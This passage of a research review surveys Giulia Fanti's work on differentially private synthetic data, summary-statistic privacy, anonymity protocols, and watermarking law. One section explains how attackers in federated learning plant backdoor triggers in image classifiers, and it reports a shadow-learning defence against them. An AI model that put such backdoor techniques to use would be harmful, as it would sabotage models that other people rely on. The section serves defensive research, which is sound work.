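$$\tilde{O}\!\left(d\,D\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon}\right)^{1/d}\right).$$

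The $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bound falls towards zero as the number of records grows, but extremely slowly in high dimensions. Halving it takes about four times as many records in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. For PrE-Text's embeddings, which have 384 dimensions, the factor is a 116-digit number. So the theorem shows that PE works given enough records, but not why it works on datasets of realistic size. The theorem is also for a slightly modified version of PE, which cleans up the noisy votes more carefully.

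The analysis is more useful on the number of rounds. Let $\Gamma_0$ be the distance between the first batch of synthetic data and the private data, and let $e$ be the error that noise and random sampling cause even after many rounds. After $T$ rounds, the distance is at most

$$e + (1-\gamma)^T(\Gamma_0 - e),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the dimension grows. If the first batch is poor, further rounds bring the distance down towards $e$. If it is already closer than $e$, more rounds can make it worse. Gonzalez and colleagues confirmed this in two-dimensional simulations. When the first batch was identical to the private data, the best number of rounds was zero.

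In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), researchers at Apple and Yale, call bounds of this kind "nearly uninformative" for embeddings. No method can avoid the problem for arbitrary data, so they took the foundation model into account. The model's variations on a text spread in only some directions of the embedding space, because most directions don't lead to sensible text. If the private data lie where these variations can reach them, the $1/d$ in the exponent becomes $1/k$, where $k$ measures the dimension of the space the model uses.

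The researchers estimate an effective dimension of about 15 for typical text generators. This is a big improvement, but if $k$ were 15, halving the bound would still take about 33,000 times as many records.

McMillan and colleagues also found a flaw in PE. Even in the easy case where data form a few well-separated clusters, the usual ways of choosing the next generation can miss a constant fraction of the clusters. Their replacement, GAPE, also uses the distances between candidates. It provably covers every cluster that is large enough, but the required size grows with the square root of the number of records. With a million records and an epsilon of 1, a cluster needs at least roughly a thousand members, so a rare disease could still be missing from the synthetic data. On real text, GAPE was competitive with existing versions of PE and covered more of the private data in several tests.

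### Does private text keep its structure?

Company records often mix free text with a fixed format. In a log of chatbot conversations, for instance, a label marks each speaker and the speakers take turns. A synthetic log without the labels may crash the software meant to process it, even if the text reads well.

*Struct-Bench* (Wang, Reis and colleagues, including Fanti and Lin, 2025) provides a test for this. Users describe the format as a context-free grammar, a set of rules like those that define a programming language, and Struct-Bench measures how many synthetic records obey the rules. It also measures recall, the share of real records that have a similar synthetic one, as an indicator of variety. The table shows two of the benchmark's seven datasets, chatbot conversations and peer reviews of AI papers, at an epsilon of 4 for the methods that use private data.

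| Method | Chats: valid format | Chats: recall | Reviews: valid format | Reviews: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 87% | 26% | 17% | 3% |
| PE with GPT-4o | 86% | 15% | 19% | 2% |
| PE with GPT-2 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-2, DP fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, DP fine-tuning with instructions | 55% | 31% | 8% | 18% |

In the first two rows, GPT-4o got the chat format right from the instructions alone, and adding PE's private votes made its output less varied. But the votes also brought the typical synthetic record closer to the real ones, so PE seems to have concentrated on common kinds of conversation and dropped others. DP fine-tuning did about as well as PE when both used GPT-2 and the same instructions, which suggests that much of PE's advantage comes from being able to use better models.

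Wang and colleagues then improved PE on the chat data, using a smaller version of Llama 3. They had the model check each conversation and repair its format. This worked best after the voting, because a repair can assign half of an answer to the wrong speaker, and such garbled conversations get fewer votes than natural ones with a bad format. They also varied only the user's questions and let the model write new answers, which made the conversations more diverse. Together, the two changes raised the share of conversations with a valid format from under 60 per cent to as much as 94 per cent.

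### The trouble with tables

Swanberg, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?*, tried PE on New York taxi records, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as the foundation model. PE did worse than two very simple methods. One made noisy counts for each column, then filled in each column independently of the others. The other added noise directly to the answers users wanted, without producing synthetic data.

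PE did best with a single round, which is consistent with the theory if later rounds add more error than they remove. Tables also lack the ready-made embeddings available for text and images, and statisticians have spent years refining simpler methods for tabular data. Swanberg and colleagues next used rows generated by Gemini in place of public data in an existing DP algorithm called JAM. The combination beat every other method, but they then found that JAM did so regardless of which public data they gave it.

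Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, got better results by removing the foundation model from PE. Their version, Tab-PE, starts with random rows and varies them by adding noise to the numbers and occasionally replacing a category with a random one. It keeps PE's private voting. Classifiers trained on its data were up to 10 per cent more accurate than those trained on data from AIM, the strongest rival, and Tab-PE ran 28 times faster.

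Tab-PE's advantage appears when many columns matter jointly. Suppose a table has three yes-or-no columns, and a label that is positive when the number of yeses is odd. If all combinations are equally common, knowing any two of the columns doesn't help predict the label, but knowing all three determines it. AIM and similar methods count only a few columns at a time, so they miss such patterns. Tab-PE compares whole rows and can find them. The older methods remain strong on the usual test datasets, which contain few such patterns. Tran and colleagues say that their results do not contradict Swanberg's, which concerned PE with a language model. According to *DPSynth* (Pravilov, 2026), Google's production software for private tables still relies on the older approach.

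Some data holders don't need synthetic records. The US Census Bureau publishes noisy counts using a method called TopDown, which adjusts the counts so that, for example, county totals add up to the state total. Fanti and three colleagues compared TopDown with synthetic data in *Benchmarking Private Population Data Release Mechanisms* (Maddi, Routray and colleagues, 2024). They used two sets of about 200,000 survey records, one from New York state and one from the whole country. The synthetic data came from three methods designed for tables, which did not include PE.

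TopDown was clearly more accurate on questions the data holder had planned for. At an epsilon of 3, it gave exactly the right count for 92 per cent of questions that combined three characteristics, such as age, sex and employment, compared with 49 per cent for MST, the best synthetic data method. TopDown's average error was at least four times lower than MST's at every epsilon tested, though its lead shrank as questions combined more characteristics.

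TopDown can answer only questions chosen in advance. Maddi and colleagues therefore recommend it when those questions are known, and synthetic data from MST when they are not or when users need individual records.

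## What has Fanti done on security, watermarking and the origin of AI-generated content?

Fanti's group has worked on two security problems that differential privacy does not solve: shared data can reveal a company's business secrets, and a participant in federated learning can sabotage the model. Fanti has no known paper on watermarking, although some of her work on anonymity is relevant to the debate about labelling AI-generated content.

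### Secrets about a whole dataset

A cloud company might share its server logs but want to hide its average load from competitors. Ordinary differential privacy methods are little help because the noise they add is as often positive as negative, so it cancels out over many records and the average remains visible. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which Fanti co-wrote, proposes a way to measure and protect the privacy of such statistics.

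The data holder chooses the secret and a tolerance, which is how close a guess must come to do harm. The privacy measure is the probability that the best possible attacker guesses the secret within that tolerance after seeing the release, so lower is better. The attacker knows the method and has some prior idea of the likely values. Distortion is the largest Wasserstein distance the method can create between the real and released data.

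Their quantisation mechanism divides the possible values of the secret into bins and moves the data to the middle of the right bin. Suppose the average load is 63 requests per second, the attacker thinks any value from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the bins are 20 wide. The company's load falls in the bin from 60 to 80, so it adds 7 to every record and releases data with an average of 70. The attacker learns only that the true average is between 60 and 80. With a tolerance of 2, the best guess covers 4 of those 20 units and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The shift is 7 here and never more than 10. In general, for tolerance $t$ and bin width $s$,

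$$\text{attacker's success} \le \frac{2t}{s}, \qquad \text{distortion} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

No other method could do much better. If the release narrowed the true average to a range of 16 units, four guesses would cover that range, and one of them would be right at least 25 per cent of the time. The range must therefore be wider than 16 to hold the attacker to 20 per cent. The released data have only one average, so it must be more than 8 units from at least one end of the range. Any method thus needs a distortion above 8, and quantisation needs 10. Lin and colleagues proved that, for averages, quantisation's distortion is always less than twice the minimum, under assumptions like those in the example.

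They also tested the method on real data. It matched the theoretical limit when hiding the average number of views across 117,277 Wikipedia pages. When hiding the 95th percentile of AT&T customers' traffic in US broadband data, it generally beat three other methods, though a few runs of a differentially private method did better because of lucky noise. These tests assumed a simple attacker who takes the released figure to be the true one, and the other methods were designed to give different guarantees.

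The method does not protect individuals' privacy, because adding 7 to every record leaves the differences between records unchanged. A company could combine it with differential privacy (DP) by generating DP synthetic records and then shifting them by an amount calculated using only those records.

Repeated releases are a bigger problem. If the company published the same data again using a bin from 50 to 70, the attacker would know the average was between 60 and 70, which would double the chance of a good guess to 40 per cent. DP has rules for adding up such losses, but this measure has none. The analysis also covers only one secret at a time and data with a single column.

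### Sabotage in federated learning

In federated learning, the server can't check the data on people's devices. An attacker who controls some of the devices can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose many cars jointly train a model to recognise road signs. The attacker's cars add a small white square to pictures of stop signs and label them as yield signs. The trained model then works normally, except that it reads a stop sign with a white square on it as a yield sign. Differential privacy (DP) limits the influence of any one participant, but this limit weakens as the attacker controls more devices.

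Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, found that existing defences fail if training continues long enough. Each round, a defence removes most of the malicious updates but misses a few, whose effect builds up over thousands of rounds. When only 3 per cent of devices were malicious, the attack eventually succeeded almost every time against every existing defence they tested. Some of these defences limit each update's size and add noise, much as DP-SGD does.

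Fanti and her three co-authors noticed that a model learns its real task before the backdoor if malicious updates are rare enough. With 3 per cent of devices malicious, a model for recognising handwritten digits reached 99 per cent accuracy while the backdoor still worked at most 1 per cent of the time. The server could therefore stop training early. But with 25 per cent malicious, the model learned the backdoor first, and a model that stops training can't adapt when the data change. Their solution, shadow learning, uses two models:

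- The main model trains continuously on every update, including the malicious ones. The server accepts its answers unless it gives the one the attacker wants, such as "yield sign".
- The shadow model decides those remaining cases. It trains only on updates that pass a filter, and it stops early. When the data for that answer change, the server trains a new shadow model from scratch.

For the filter, each device averages the main model's internal representations of its yield sign pictures and sends the average to the server, which discards devices with unusual averages.

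The table shows how often the attack succeeded on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs also used to test Private Evolution.

| Malicious devices | Digits: best existing defence | Digits: shadow learning | Photos: best existing defence | Photos: shadow learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 87.3% | 3.6% |
| 35% | 99.0% | 3.1% | 89.0% | 9.7% |
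| 45% | 98.8% | 5.0% | 88.9% | 18.7% |

This is a very large improvement, and accuracy on ordinary digits stayed above 99.5 per cent. But the defence needs information that users may want to keep private. In a harder test, where devices held different kinds of data, the attack succeeded 3 to 11 per cent of the time. When each device sent only an average over all its pictures, which reveals less, the attack succeeded 57 to 74 per cent of the time, because honest devices differed so much that the malicious ones no longer stood out. Sending a separate representation of each relevant picture cut the rate to between 1 and 5 per cent but reduced privacy further.

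The server also needs access to each device's individual update, which PrE-Text prevents by using secure aggregation. Wang and colleagues say their framework can be extended to secure aggregation. The defence doesn't require knowing exactly which answer the attacker wants. With 30 per cent of devices malicious, it still worked when only one of the ten digits could be ruled out as the target. However, all the tests used image classifiers. A chatbot has no short list of possible answers, so the method doesn't transfer directly to generative models.

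### No known work on watermarking

A watermark is a signal hidden in generated content for software to detect later. Publication lists that run to September 2025 include no paper by Fanti on watermarking, and her own website, with news up to April 2026, has nothing on the subject. Neither source contains a statement of her views on labelling AI content. She has, however, worked on image generators. dblp lists two 2024 papers, *Improving the Training of Rectified Flows* and *Truncated Consistency Models*, on models related to diffusion models. Her work closest to watermarking concerns the hidden meanings of messages and their senders' identities.

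In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021), Fanti and her co-authors tried to help moderators find coded language. Social media companies often block certain words, so drug dealers write "pot" or "ice" instead. A company can't simply ban these words too, because people also use them to talk about cooking and drinks.

The software takes sentences that contain a known drug name and hides the name. It discards sentences that give too little context, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", where almost anything fits. It then uses a language model to fill the gap in the rest, and words that fit well may be euphemisms. Another program identifies which drug each euphemism refers to. At best, 40 to 45 per cent of the top 20 suggestions were correct, well ahead of earlier methods, but a human moderator still has to check them.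 The system also found real euphemisms that were missing from the researchers' answer list. The method analyses only what a message means, so it can't show whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Hiding who started a message

In earlier work, Fanti studied how to hide who started a message. When a message spreads from friend to friend at roughly equal speed in all directions, the person who started it tends to be near the middle of the group that has received it. Someone who knows the friendship network and can see who has the message can therefore often identify the author. *Spy vs. Spy* (2014), by Fanti, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, introduced a protocol called adaptive diffusion to prevent this. Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues extended the analysis in *Hiding the Rumor Source* (2015).

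The author sends the message to one random contact, who becomes the "virtual source" and passes it on to their other contacts. The virtual source then repeatedly either keeps this role or hands it to a random contact further from the author. Each time, the software spreads the message so that the current virtual source is again exactly in the middle of the group that has received it. The author could then be almost anywhere in that group, including at its edge.

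Suppose everyone has four contacts and the network has no loops. After ten time steps, 485 people have the message. Each of them except the virtual source is equally likely to be the author, so the best guess has a 1 in 484 chance of being right. The message takes at most twice as long to reach a given number of people as it would if it spread as fast as possible.

The exact guarantee requires an infinite network in which everyone has the same number of contacts. Simulations on part of Facebook's network gave nearly the best possible protection. But Fanti and colleagues assumed that everybody forwards the message and that nobody monitors the underlying internet traffic. Anonymity also protects people who spread lies. *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025), a survey that credits Fanti and colleagues with first studying this problem, warns that hiding sources makes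 it harder to hold people accountable for false information.

### Proving that anonymous people follow the rules

People can sometimes be held accountable without being named. In *Conan* (2024), Zhou, Fanti and Shi consider an anonymous vote in which each person may choose several candidates but may not choose the same candidate twice. A network shuffles all the votes, so the server can't tell which votes came from the same person. Each voter must then prove that they obeyed the rule without revealing their votes.

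A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Voters could use one to show that they know a valid set of votes in the pool. But then a group of cheaters could all point to the same valid set. Conan prevents this by checking that the sets people claim add up to the whole pool.

Suppose each candidate has a number. Alice votes for 2 and 5, and Bob votes for 3 and 5. After they have locked in their claims, the server picks a random number, say 10. Each voter subtracts their candidates' numbers from it and multiplies the results:

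$$\text{Alice: } (10-2)(10-5)=40, \qquad \text{Bob: } (10-3)(10-5)=35.$$

They also prove in zero knowledge that they calculated these answers from valid votes. The product of the answers is 1,400. The server does the same calculation with the shuffled votes 2, 3, 5 and 5, and also gets $8 \times 7 \times 5 \times 5 = 1{,}400$. If Bob had voted for 5 twice but claimed 3 and 5, the product of the answers would be 1,000 and the server would detect the fraud. The real system uses much larger numbers, so a cheat has almost no chance of passing by luck.

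This simple version leaks information, because the server could try different pairs of votes until it found one that gave Alice's answer of 40. Conan therefore adds random decoy terms, which hide the individual answers but still allow the overall check. It requires about 2.2 to 2.6 kilobytes of extra data and usually under half a second of extra computing per participant, however many people take part. If the check fails, an optional step identifies some of the cheats without accusing anyone honest. This step requires another megabyte of data and 4.6 seconds of computing per person.

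Conan could also limit the values that devices send in federated learning. This would stop crude sabotage, but not a backdoor that uses values in the normal range.

### Watermarks, signed metadata and the law

DataNorth's *AI Watermarks* distinguishes watermarks, which are part of the content itself, from signed provenance metadata, which is a separate record attached to the file. The record can include which program made an image and how someone edited it, and its cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has changed the record since. But the record is easily lost, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark can survive copying but usually carries less information and needs a suitable detector. Srinivasan (2024) points out that developers can build detectors only for their own watermarks, so checking content from many companies requires coordination. Watermarks can also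 fail under heavy editing or reprocessing, and the engineer Hanqing Guo told The Innovator that no watermark is perfectly robust, so the absence of one doesn't prove that a person made the content.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. An amendment, which the law firm Cooley says entered into force on 27 July, delayed some of the Act's other deadlines. According to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, it also gave systems already on the market four more months to comply with the marking duty. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this period ended on 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or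 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act lets providers use watermarks, metadata or other methods, according to Adobe Experience League.

### Origin, anonymity and synthetic data

Fanti's research suggests several consequences for these policies, though these are inferences from her work and not her stated views. One is that proof of origin can conflict with anonymity. Adaptive diffusion would be useless if every message carried its author's signature. A rule for marking AI output need not identify the user, because a watermark can show only that a certain model produced a text. But if the watermark included an account number, the company could trace every copy to a customer. Similarly, if a camera signs all its photographs with its own key, anyone can link them to one another, which could endanger someone photographing a protest.

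Techniques like those in Conan could reduce this conflict. A camera could prove that it holds a key from an approved manufacturer without revealing which key. Conan alone wouldn't be enough, because it can check only the submitted data, not whether a person or a chatbot chose the votes.

Synthetic datasets may need labels too. An engineer who mistakes synthetic network logs for real ones might conclude that a rare fault never happens, when the generator left it out. The EU rule covers text and media, but it's unclear whether it covers a table of numbers. A note in the file would inform an honest recipient, but could disappear when someone copies the rows or trains a model on them. Some watermarks survive training. *BitMark* (2025) describes one for images that also appears in the output of new models trained on the marked images. However, *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive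 Image Generative Models* (2025) found that others, including ZoDiac, don't carry over.

Adding a watermark to finished DP synthetic data wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but a detailed label could. If a hospital stated the exact number of patients whose records it used, that number would reveal something about the private data, so DP would require adding noise to it.

A DP guarantee also can't replace a label. A file of random numbers generated without any patient data satisfies DP with epsilon and delta both zero, so the guarantee doesn't show that the hospital produced the file or used real records. A signature could confirm that the file came from the hospital, but the recipient would still have to trust the hospital's account of how it made the data. A watermark doesn't provide privacy, because if a generator has memorised a patient's record, marking the output as synthetic does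 nothing to protect that patient.
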